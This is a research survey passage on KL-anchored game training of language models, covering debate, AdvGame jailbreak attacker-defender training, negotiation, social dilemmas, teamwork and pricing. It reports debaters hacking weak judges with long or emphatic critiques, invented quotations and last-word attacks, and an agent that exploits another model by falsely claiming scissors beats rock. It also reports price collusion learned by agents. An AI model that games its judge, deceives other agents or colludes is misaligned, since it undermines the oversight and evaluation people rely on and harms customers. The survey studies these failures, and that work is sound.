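The judge's verdicts define the game, so an equilibrium is only as good as the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. In game-theoretic terms, the critic had learned successfully, because it had found a very good reply to the judge's actual behaviour. But when the critic wins regardless of how good the solution is, the generator has almost nothing to learn from.

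Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, and penalizing longer ones, prevented this takeover. The limits change the rules of the game rather than how the players learn it. However, a critic may need more words than the limit allows to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

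Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. Their debaters were 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models working on competition mathematics, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution emphatically. In a four-turn version, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After about 50 updates, the judge's verdicts in this version became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge was also misled, but more slowly.

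Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right, and also give the critic the last word. If the judge believes emphatic claims, backward induction leads to the same behaviour. The models seem to have successfully learned a badly designed game, so better convergence would not have fixed the problem.

Yet the generator's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy fell between that of a generator trained only on the judge's verdicts and that of one trained with the answer key. A generator can learn even when it usually loses, as long as correct solutions lose less often than incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, for example, the generator rarely wins, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to win. If the judge accepted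 neither, the generator would have nothing to learn from. The plotted results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results mainly to the starting model. Wells and colleagues' debaters could already solve most of their easier problems and had only 768 tokens for private reasoning. The studies also used different judges and rules, so it's hard to say which factor mattered most.

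A moderate KL anchor could have limited the critic's bluffs and kept most of its real objections, but only if the judge rewarded real objections much more. Suppose the reference critic attacks a correct solution 5% of the time, and that this bluff wins 30% of the judge's votes while conceding wins none. The anchored critic then bluffs 99% of the time at β = 0.04, but only 19% of the time at β = 0.2. Suppose the reference critic also raises a real flaw 5% of the time, and that doing so wins 90% of the votes. At β = 0.2, the anchored critic raises the flaw 83% of the time.

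A model can also exploit a judge without moving far from its reference. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by sampling up to 20 replies and keeping the best one. Choosing the best of n replies gives a policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or 2.05 for n = 20. An anchor of β = 0.1 would therefore subtract at most about 0.2 from the reward. When solutions to coding problems were selected by the judge's verdict alone, the generator's win rate rose but its accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect. The test used only ten problems, and Gould and colleagues note that the small gains in accuracy from optimization were not statistically significant.

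Another turn can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. In two-turn debates, the critic then relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution. When the generator could reply to the critique, the judge became more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of two-turn debate with the normal judge. But the arguments did not become more honest, because the generator now had the last word and learned to use capital letters and accusations.

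Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, instead of for winning, doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and used the answer key to train two critics. One was trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do so reasonably well. The other was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and improved only slowly. A critic could learn to recognize many errors, but it had trouble getting the judge to act on them.

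Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that even rare errors by the judge can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and must learn them from verdicts. A mistake means that the first debater proposed a wrong answer. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem in which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d·k. The error rate may therefore stay many times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning it can approach the rate of wrong feedback.

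Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that opposing debaters never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent who wants to win has no reason to ask the question that would best reveal the judge's standards. These examples are worst cases, so they don't show how often language models would fail this way. They do show that whether truthful play is an equilibrium is a separate question from whether debaters can discover it, a distinction that equilibrium theory tends to blur.

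### Attackers and defenders with separate weights

AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, is closer to the setting of anchored game theory because its attacker and defender are separate models, each with its own reference model. The attacker rewrites a request and must keep its meaning. It wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The defender is rewarded for the opposite in each case, but it must also write a coherent reply. Paulus and colleagues chose non-zero-sum rewards because in a zero-sum version the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

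A judge compares two replies to the same rewritten request, and the defender learns from the result by DPO. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of rewritten requests. Each of these comes with the better of the defender's two replies, so the attacker practises against a slightly improved opponent. DPO relies on the formula for the best anchored policy π*, which implies this reward difference between replies a and b:

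q(a) − q(b) = β · {log[π*(a)/ρ(a)] − log[π*(b)/ρ(b)]}

The method assumes that this difference equals the log-odds that the judge prefers a to b. It then adjusts the policy until the right-hand side matches the judge's choices, without computing a reward.

Both models have β = 0.1 in every run, which is a weak anchor on this scale. If the judge prefers a to b 60% of the time, the formula multiplies the odds of a over b by 58 relative to the reference. A 73% preference multiplies them by about 22,000. When the judge always prefers the same reply, the log-odds are infinite and the anchor sets no limit.

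The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded on two safety benchmarks, so lower is better. ArenaHard measures general usefulness, so higher is better. Self-RedTeam (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier method in which one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game.

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | ArenaHard |
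|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 51.5 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame with DPO, attacker not learning to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| AdvGame with DPO, judge scores replies separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| AdvGame with DPO, no averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6 |

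The DPO version also resisted attacks that adapt to the model under test. The success rates of two automated methods that write natural-language attacks fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. Paulus and colleagues had not trained against attacks that directly optimize strings of characters, and the success rate of one such method fell less, from 62% to 25%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against that method, at 23%.

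Llama 3.1 8B also became safer, but its rate of answering harmless requests that resemble attacks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too limited to write many difficult harmless requests, so the defender got little practice recognizing them. Reaching an equilibrium does not help much in situations that the players rarely encounter during training.

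### What the averaged models do

Averaging made the largest difference in these experiments. In the main version, a running average of each model's parameters generates the training conversations, and this average is also the model that the researchers keep at the end. They call 0.95 its decay rate. This normally means that the average moves 5% of the way toward the learner at each update, and so takes about 14 updates to absorb half of a change. (Their formula, read literally, would move it 95% of the way, which would make it almost identical to the learner.)

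The running averages stand in for Nash-MD's blend of the current policy with the reference, which takes too much compute to sample from. Unlike that blend, a running average has no permanent tie to the reference. Turning averaging off raised the rate of successful HarmBench attacks from 4.7% to 19.9% even though the fixed anchors in the loss remained, which shows that an anchor of β = 0.1 was not enough for good results by itself.

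The averages probably helped by smoothing out noisy updates, both in the training data and in the final model, rather than by stopping a cycle. In matching pennies, learning against an average of the opponent makes cycling worse, because each player responds to the other's past strategies. Suppose learning is continuous and there is no anchor. Near the centre, players who respond to the current opponent circle at a constant distance. If each instead responds to an average that closes the gap to the opponent's current strategy at a rate of 3 per unit of time, the swings grow more than fivefold with each cycle. This problem doesn't arise where the turn-taking argument applies.

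The benefit of generating conversations with averaged models also depends on the learning algorithm. In the GRPO version, it raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 14.9% to 33.6%. DPO can learn from pairs of replies that another model wrote, whereas GRPO works best on replies from the current policy. Even without averaging, rewards were much less stable in the GRPO version than in the DPO version. Both used β = 0.1, but their rewards are on different scales, so their KL anchors were not equally strong.

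Paulus and colleagues did not vary β or play late models against early ones. Their DPO runs had smooth reward curves, which are consistent with the predicted convergence but don't establish it. When the judge scored each reply separately instead of comparing two, the measured rewards looked better, but the defender became less safe. As in debate, the players had probably learned to exploit the judge.

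### Does the attacker need to learn?

There is little reason to train two models together unless it works better than training against a fixed set of attacks. In AdvGame, training the defender against a fixed attacker, which had learned to follow the required format but not to win, hardly changed the HarmBench result but raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 16.6%.

Wen and colleagues, who also trained Qwen2.5-7B, found a different pattern. They used a separate attacker that had first been trained on examples of rewritten requests. The attacker and defender then took turns learning while the other stayed frozen, each with a KL penalty in its GRPO objective. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against the resulting defender, compared with 12.7% against a defender trained with a fixed attacker. But the defender trained with a learning attacker answered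 more harmless requests that resembled attacks, 96.8% compared with 91.6%, and more of the harmless requests in a second test, 94.5% compared with 81.2%. Training against a learning attacker seems to have made the defender distinguish requests more precisely rather than refuse more of them.

In debate, the opponent's learning mattered more. Kenton and colleagues used existing models as fixed critics in preliminary runs and got results no better than with no critic. All three findings are compatible with the theory of turn-taking games. The last player's best replies are the same whether or not the opponent learns, but the opponent's learning changes which situations that player practises on. Those situations can matter a great deal for a network that has to generalize from limited practice.

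Wen and colleagues also prove that, at the equilibrium of their game, a defender that always has a safe reply available gives only safe replies to every attack. The proof leaves out the KL penalty in their training objective, and an anchored policy never rules out a reply completely. Suppose the reference answers a certain attack unsafely half the time, the reward for a safe answer is higher by 1, and β is 0.1. The anchored defender would still answer unsafely about once in 22,000 tries. That rate is low, but an attacker who can try many times could still get an unsafe answer.

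### What shared weights change

The theory assumes that each player can change its policy without changing anyone else's. When the roles share weights, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates and Self-RedTeam, training one role can also change the other's policy, so the last player may no longer settle independently.

A small game shows how this can make the turn-taking prediction fail. Player 1 makes a cautious or a bold move. After a bold move, player 2 replies harshly or mildly and gets the same reward either way. Player 1 gets 0 for a cautious move, 1 for a bold move with a mild reply, and −1 for a bold move with a harsh reply. Both players' reference policies are 50/50. If the players have separate weights and learn continuously, player 2 converges to 50/50 from any starting point at any positive β, and player 1 then does too.

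Now suppose that whenever training changes one player's log-odds, the other's change by half as much in the same direction. If player 2 is harsh, player 1 learns caution, and the same update also makes player 2 harsher, until the anchors pull both back past the middle. The equilibrium is the same as before, but swings near it die out only if β is above 0.125. At β = 0.1, they grow until player 1 moves almost all the way between caution and boldness, and they never settle.

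Sharing weights is not always so harmful. In matching pennies, the same spillover leaves the damping from the anchor unchanged and only makes the players circle a little more slowly. The effect depends on the game and on which habits the two roles share. Kenton and colleagues recognize that the roles in their debates may interfere with each other's learning, but separate weights would double the memory required. Any interference was too weak to produce a visible cycle at the lower learning rate.

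The case against sharing one model between the two roles seems stronger in safety training. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. A shared model may also learn to refuse in both roles, so the defender has no attacks to practise on. Wen and colleagues add that the roles' opposing goals produce conflicting updates to the same parameters.

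The results agree with these arguments but don't isolate the cause. AdvGame with GRPO is the version closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate weights and non-zero-sum rewards. It lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks only from 16.8% to 14.9%, though it nearly halved that of WildJailbreak attacks. Most of the further improvement came with DPO, comparative judging and averaged models. Wen and colleagues also used separate weights but kept the safety rewards zero-sum. Their method beat Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak too, with an attack success rate of 19.8% compared with 44.2% in their own evaluation. This suggests that zero-sum rewards were not Self-RedTeam's main weakness. Nobody in these studies trained the same game with both shared and separate weights, which would isolate the effect of sharing them.

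Shared training can also fail because one role wins more often than the other. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reply's reward and reinforce the reply if the result is positive. In tic-tac-toe between weak players, whoever moves first tends to win. If both roles share one baseline, training reinforces most of the first player's moves and discourages most of the second player's, regardless of their quality. These effects cancel on average, but in a finite batch they add noise to the weights that both roles use.

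*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran into this kind of instability when training a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. With a shared baseline, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. Keeping a separate running average of rewards for each game and role prevented this. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trained a similar model on competitive and cooperative games, also normalizes rewards separately for each player. It assigns credit turn by turn, so that a good move in a lost game doesn't get the same penalty as the mistake that lost it. Wells and colleagues likewise compared generators only with generators and critics only with critics.

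None of these fixes involves a reference model. They reduce noise in the updates, and that noise can destabilize training even in a game with a single equilibrium and no tendency to cycle. Tic-tac-toe is such a game if the players are anchored, since both can see the whole board. In the poker game, each player's card is hidden and good play requires bluffing at random, so the turn-taking argument doesn't apply and unanchored learners may well cycle. The game is small enough to compute exploitability exactly, so training language models on it with and without an anchor would test the convergence theory much more precisely than any of the debate experiments.

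## Experiments with negotiation, social dilemmas and teamwork

Two negotiators want different shares of the same goods, but both lose if they fail to agree, so the convergence proofs for zero-sum and potential games don't cover negotiation. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used negotiation test, the game Deal or No Deal. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has its own private values for them. They exchange messages, then each privately claims a set of items. If the claims add up exactly to the pool, each player scores the value of its items, up to 10 points. Otherwise both score zero.

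### Keeping negotiators in English

Lewis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on human dialogues and then improved them by reinforcement learning in self-play, but the networks' language drifted during self-play until people could no longer understand it. The reward doesn't prevent this drift, because a private code shared by both copies earns as much reward as English. The researchers therefore alternated self-play with more supervised training on human dialogues.

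Supervised training on human text works as an anchor because it minimizes the average of −log π over that text, which equals the forward KL divergence from human text to the model, plus a constant. Like GRPO's penalty, it does little to stop rare behaviour from spreading. It also didn't stop self-play from making the negotiators lie more.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and no such anchor. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. Each player's reward is the value of its own items plus λ times the value of the other player's. The game is cooperative at λ = 1, mixed at λ = 0 and strictly competitive at λ = −1.

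The table gives average scores before training and at the best round. A perfect pair would average 7.5 in the mixed game and 15 in the cooperative one, where each player's score includes the other's points.

| Game | Self-play, before | Self-play, best | With humans, before | With humans, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The model's English remained usable, and the share of false or inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a private code to develop, or that stronger language models are less prone to drift.

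Most of the improvement came from the model completing more games. In mixed self-play, the agreement rate rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. In mixed games with humans that ended in agreement, scores did not rise with training. The model learned to follow the rules and make consistent claims, but it did not learn to bargain better.

The model also showed signs of overfitting to its own copy. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on mixed-game dialogues written by GPT-4 before starting self-play. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score against itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with humans fell from 5.8 to 3.6. The drop could be partly noise, because the 1,175 human games were spread over many models, but self-play scores alone would not have revealed it.

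In the competitive version, the model learned to claim the items that the other player should receive. When both copies do this, their claims still add up to the pool, so the mistake doesn't hurt them, but it ruins the deal with anyone else. In preliminary games, about 95% of attempts with humans ended without agreement, and the model didn't improve against GPT-4 either.

This doesn't contradict the theory of zero-sum games, because the training objective was not quite zero-sum. Too few games had a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept dialogues that ended in an agreement worth zero. Both copies therefore benefited from agreeing, and ordinary and swapped claims became two rival conventions. An anchor could have favoured ordinary claims only if the base model already made them reliably, but the base model reached agreement in fewer than 7% of games.

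### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Deal or No Deal punishes mutual greed automatically, since two players who both claim everything get nothing. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used games without this protection. Each lasts ten rounds:

- The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier theory section. The actions are called A and B so that models are less likely to recognize the game.
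- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message before they make their claims, and both then see the hands and claims.

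In the two splitting games, if the claims exceed the supply, the players receive items in proportion to their claims. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5. If the loser claims nothing, the winner gets 100 and the average rises to 50. The loser gives up 5 points so that the winner gains 50, which benefits the loser only if the winner does the same when the hands are reversed.

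The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play with a multi-turn version of GRPO, in which each player maximized its own reward. Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them initially cooperated more than greedy players would, but this extra cooperation disappeared during training. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma went directly from poor play to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

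Piche and colleagues used a weak KL anchor or none. In the prisoner's dilemma, they used a small entropy bonus and no KL penalty. In the splitting games, they used GRPO's KL loss term toward the base model, with a coefficient of 0.001. They did not report varying the coefficient.

### Changing what the model learns from

The same paper adapts *Advantage Alignment*, a method first developed for small networks, to language models. A player's *advantage* in a round, Aₜ, is how much more discounted reward it earned from that round on than it averaged in other games with the same random draws. Ordinary training reinforces player 1's words in round t in proportion to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

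Aₜ¹ + w · γ · Aₜ² · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A_k¹

where the superscripts 1 and 2 identify the players, γ is the discount factor, and w is the weight of the new term. The sum measures how well player 1 has done so far. If it has done well, training favours actions that help player 2, and if it has done badly, training favours actions that hurt player 2.

Split No-Comm uses w = 1 and γ = 0.9. For example, player 1 might make a concession in round 2 that lowers its own advantage to −0.5 and raises player 2's to 2. If player 1's advantage in round 1 was 1, the new term is 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.62 and the total is 1.12, so training reinforces the concession. If player 1's advantage in round 1 was −1, the new term is −1.62 and the total is −2.12, so training discourages it.

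The formula comes from assuming that the opponent is a quantal-response player, with w as the inverse of its β. A strongly anchored opponent would hardly react to rewards and punishments, so the new term would have less weight under the theory. Training also requires the other player's advantages. A developer training copies of one model has access to these, but rival companies would have to share them.

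During training, half the opponents were earlier versions of the model. The table shows average rewards per round for the resulting Qwen2.5-7B agents, with the first-named player's reward first:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Aligned and aligned | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
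| Aligned and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Aligned and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The cooperators in Split No-Comm follow a fixed rule, and those in Trust-and-Split come from training both players on the sum of their rewards. Greedy agents exploit these cooperators heavily but gain little from the aligned agents, which soon retaliate. The aligned agents also take some advantage of partners that never retaliate, so they are not simply playing tit-for-tat.

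Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a frozen opponent in Trust-and-Split. The new agent learned to cooperate with an aligned agent, but it learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model run with little reasoning, within about 50 updates. It sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and gave up coins. The same thing happened against GPT-5 nano in a single run.

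The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended with the models acting greedily. In the failed runs across the three games, the program that generated text and the program that computed updates began to assign different probabilities to the same tokens, as in the *Ring-Zero* crash. The models then stopped following the required format. Olmo 3 7B, trained in Trust-and-Split with the same settings, broke down and produced malformed text in all three runs. The KL coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent this, although a larger one might have.

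### Partners who have not met

In teamwork, the players share a reward, but working may reduce a player's own share, so each would like the other to do the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. When one player always works and the other never does, neither gains by changing. But if two players who have each learned to leave the work to a partner are later paired together, neither works.

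An entropy bonus helps only if it is large. With a weight of 0.2, the game still has two equilibria in which one player works 88% of the time and the other 20%. Above about 0.25, these equilibria disappear, but only because both players become nearly random. Each then works about 55% of the time, and the job goes undone one time in five.

Qu and colleagues instead train each player against an adversary that imitates its partner but tries to lower the player's reward u. The adversary pays a KL penalty for departing from the partner's current policy π₂, so its best policy is

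p(b) ∝ π₂(b) · exp(−τ · E[u | b])

where E[u | b] is the player's expected reward when the partner does b. This is the formula for an anchored policy with the reward reversed, β = 1/τ, and the partner as a moving reference. It doesn't tie any player to a base model. The parameter τ sets how cautious the player is.

If the partner works 95% of the time, a player who never works normally expects a payoff of 0.95, while working guarantees 0.6. With the adversary and its penalty included, never working is worth 0.92 at τ = 1 but only 0.30 at τ = 10. In the full game at τ = 10, with the entropy weight still at 0.2, the only equilibrium has both players working 79% of the time, and the job goes undone 4% of the time. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, enough caution rules out any given level of free-riding.

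In a small kitchen game based on Overcooked, ordinary PPO with an entropy weight of 0.1 learned free-riding in all 30 runs. With caution added, both players worked, and they did as well with partners from other runs as with the partners they had trained with. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and disappeared at higher ones.

The language-model experiment used pairs of Qwen models that discussed grade-school mathematics problems before giving their final answers. The researchers then paired models of different sizes that had not trained together. A problem counted as solved only if both gave the right answer:

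| Pair, by number of parameters | Ordinary training | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 billion | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 billion | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 billion | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 billion | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 billion | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 billion | 70.6% | 73.2% |

Every pair improved, mostly by two to four points. The trained models also did better with an untrained Llama model, by 1.7 to 8.5 points. When exactly one player was correct after the first round, risk-averse pairs were more likely to end with both correct and less likely to end with both wrong. The published uncertainty covers repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so the 13.8-point gain for one pair could partly reflect an unusually poor baseline run.

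A model can also raise joint accuracy by deferring to its partner. With ordinary training, the smallest model does better alongside the 4-billion-parameter model than the much larger 3-billion-parameter model does, probably because it adopts its partner's answers more readily. When paired with the weak Llama model, the smallest model reaches only 38% accuracy itself.

### Choosing one convention

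Teammates who all do their share can still fail if they follow different conventions. *DICE* tries to prevent this with an entropy bonus strong enough to leave only one equilibrium. The weight of the bonus can differ between agents and situations. The equilibrium is unique if the smallest weight exceeds L_c, the *coupling* between the agents. L_c is an upper bound on how strongly departures from equilibrium can reinforce one another, the effect that G measured in the theory of convergence. Under the same condition, with further smoothness assumptions and small enough steps, learning also converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate.

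The paper's example has two conventions, worth 1 and 0.7 to each agent. A simpler, stricter version of the condition guarantees a single equilibrium when the entropy weight is above 0.425, but the actual threshold for a single equilibrium is about 0.261. Just above 0.261, the agents use the better convention about 97.5% of the time. The default training weights, between 0.01 and 0.1, are much lower and would leave both conventions stable in this game.

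*DICE* comes in two versions. DICE-PC leaves the language models frozen and learns which generation settings, such as sampling temperature, each of three agents should use. DICE-FT fine-tunes the agents, with a proximal limit on each update, and rejects updates that take a model too far from its pretrained reference. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC beat the best prompting method with models of the same size by 4.3 points on average, and DICE-FT beat the best comparable multi-agent fine-tuning method by 8.5 points.

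Some of these gains come from DICE-PC sampling eight joint attempts and selecting the best, rather than from choosing an equilibrium. With only one attempt, it scored 79.8%, compared with 78.5% for the same three agents with fixed settings, so learned coordination added 1.3 points. There is no similar breakdown for DICE-FT, which scored slightly below DICE-PC on all six benchmarks.

*DICE* also tested different strengths of the entropy bonus, using DICE-PC. The table shows results in a text version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and in Overcooked with unfamiliar partners:

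| Entropy weight relative to default | Hanabi score | Overcooked score |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16.1 | 106.2 |
| One half | 17.8 | 109.1 |
| Default | 18.7 | 110.6 |
| Double | 18.0 | 108.3 |
| Four times | 15.4 | 103.7 |

The Hanabi score was 14.3 with no entropy bonus. A moderate bonus therefore helped teammates coordinate, but a strong one interfered with good play. This result may not carry over to social dilemmas, because Hanabi players have no reason to exploit each other.

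The researchers caution that their condition may be too conservative for language models and treat it mainly as a design principle. Measuring L_c through a whole language model takes too much computation, so they estimated it only in Hanabi, where a small network chose the frozen models' actions. They report that the smallest entropy weight exceeded L_c by 0.074, which is hard to reconcile with the default minimum weight of 0.01 because L_c would have to be negative. On the large benchmarks, they instead monitored how far the policies moved, which can't establish that the equilibrium is unique. Even a unique equilibrium may be poor. In the planning tests, some teams settled on a consistent way of working that broke the task's hard constraints.

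### Would a stronger anchor have kept the models cooperative?

The greedy and aligned agents had the same KL coefficient in each game, so the anchor can't explain why only the aligned agents cooperated. When Piche and colleagues removed the alignment term but kept the earlier opponents, all three runs in each game became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the aligned agents learned to cooperate with no KL penalty. The objective therefore mattered more than an anchor of the strength tested, but these comparisons don't show what a stronger anchor would do.

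A rough calculation for Trust-and-Split suggests that it could make a large difference. Suppose that a base model with the losing hand gives up the coins 95% of the time, and that its claim comes down to a single token. Claiming everything instead earns 5 points, or 0.05 after Piche and colleagues divide rewards by 100. If the players meet only once, GRPO's form of the penalty gives these equilibria:

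| KL coefficient | How often the losing player gives up the coins |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (the value used) | 2% |
| 0.01 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

So the anchor used was about a hundred times too weak to preserve most of this restraint. Running the same self-play training at all three values would test the prediction directly, and would be most informative for a model that cooperates at the start. Llama and Gemma played the splitting games badly before training, and a strong anchor would have preserved that poor play too.

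Even at 0.1, the anchor would preserve restraint but would not make the model retaliate against greedy partners. In Trust-and-Split, cooperators that didn't retaliate earned 17.5 per round against greedy agents, less than greedy agents earned against each other. An anchor can preserve reciprocity only if the reference model already reciprocates. Piche and colleagues tested this by prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. The model largely reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in either splitting game. An anchor would therefore have had little reliable reciprocity to preserve in those two games, so the agents had to learn it from a different objective.

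## Experiments with pricing and trading

The reciprocity that helped the agents in Trust-and-Split would cost customers money if the agents were competing sellers. Simpler software has learned similar behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning sellers set prices without communicating. The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price and to answer price cuts with cuts of their own. This took around 1.5 million rounds, which Luo and colleagues call a prohibitively long horizon. Fish and colleagues later got high prices from language models within a few hundred rounds by prompting alone.

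Tran and Yu trained language models in the same pricing game. Two firms each pay 1 per unit sold. More customers choose the cheaper firm as the price gap widens, and some buy nothing. If each firm maximizes only its own current profit, both charge 1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge 1.93.

### Auditing a price cut

The audit forces a one-round price cut in a copy of a running market and compares the rival's later prices with those in the original. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference should come from the cut. In a check without a forced cut, models on the researchers' own servers gave the same answer in both versions 94–98% of the time.

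Even a firm that cares only about current profit responds to a rival's price cut, lowering its own price by roughly 0.4 for each 1.0 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it exceeds that baseline and the rival's cut is unprofitable. They measure profitability by adding up the rival's discounted profit over several rounds, usually nine.

The audit detects punishment by algorithms already known to punish. In a re-run of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, after one firm cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money. But these Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival *raised* its price, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual price rather than to cheating in particular.

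The baseline also weakens part of the evidence from prompted models. Fish and colleagues found that a firm's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the firm were punishing price cuts. But when Tran and Yu told a model to maximize only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish, this correlation was twice as strong as the one reported for GPT-4. Of nine prompted models they audited in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Other models wrote about price wars but never engaged in one. GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10% cut, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

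### What each rival teaches

The main training runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and GRPO. The model saw the last eight rounds of prices and played 16-round episodes, and each price earned credit for later profits as well as immediate ones. In self-play, one policy set both firms' prices. In the other runs, the rival followed a script. Tran and Yu then paired each trained policy with a copy of itself and audited the pair:

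| Training rival | Average price | Profit (competitive = 1) | Copy's response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 | – |
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The gains are in units of one round's competitive profit.

The untrained model prices so high that it sells almost nothing. Self-play brings it close to the competitive price within 50 iterations. Because the price is already near that level, a further cut loses money even without punishment. But the model learns a fixed markup of 0.50 over cost. When all costs and values were multiplied by ten, it still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

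Against tit-for-tat, a price cut wins customers for only one round before tit-for-tat matches it, so the model learns to keep its price high. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model gets no practice at responding to a cut. When copies of the model play each other, they don't retaliate against price cuts.

The cheater normally charges the monopoly price, but from the third round on it undercuts by 10–25% about half the time. Against this rival, the model learns to copy the last price it saw. Two copies of this model charge the same prices and earn nearly the same profits as the tit-for-tat pair, but now a 10% cut loses money. By the definition used here, only the second pair is colluding, which can't be determined from prices alone.

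### How firmly the copies enforce high prices

Seven of the nine cheater-trained policies kept prices high when paired with themselves, and prices collapsed in the other two pairs. In four of the seven high-price pairs, a 10% price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two of them. With only nine runs, the 95% interval for that four-in-nine rate is wide, from 14% to 79%. In tests of larger Qwen models and a small Llama model, three of nine pairs kept prices high and made the cut unprofitable.

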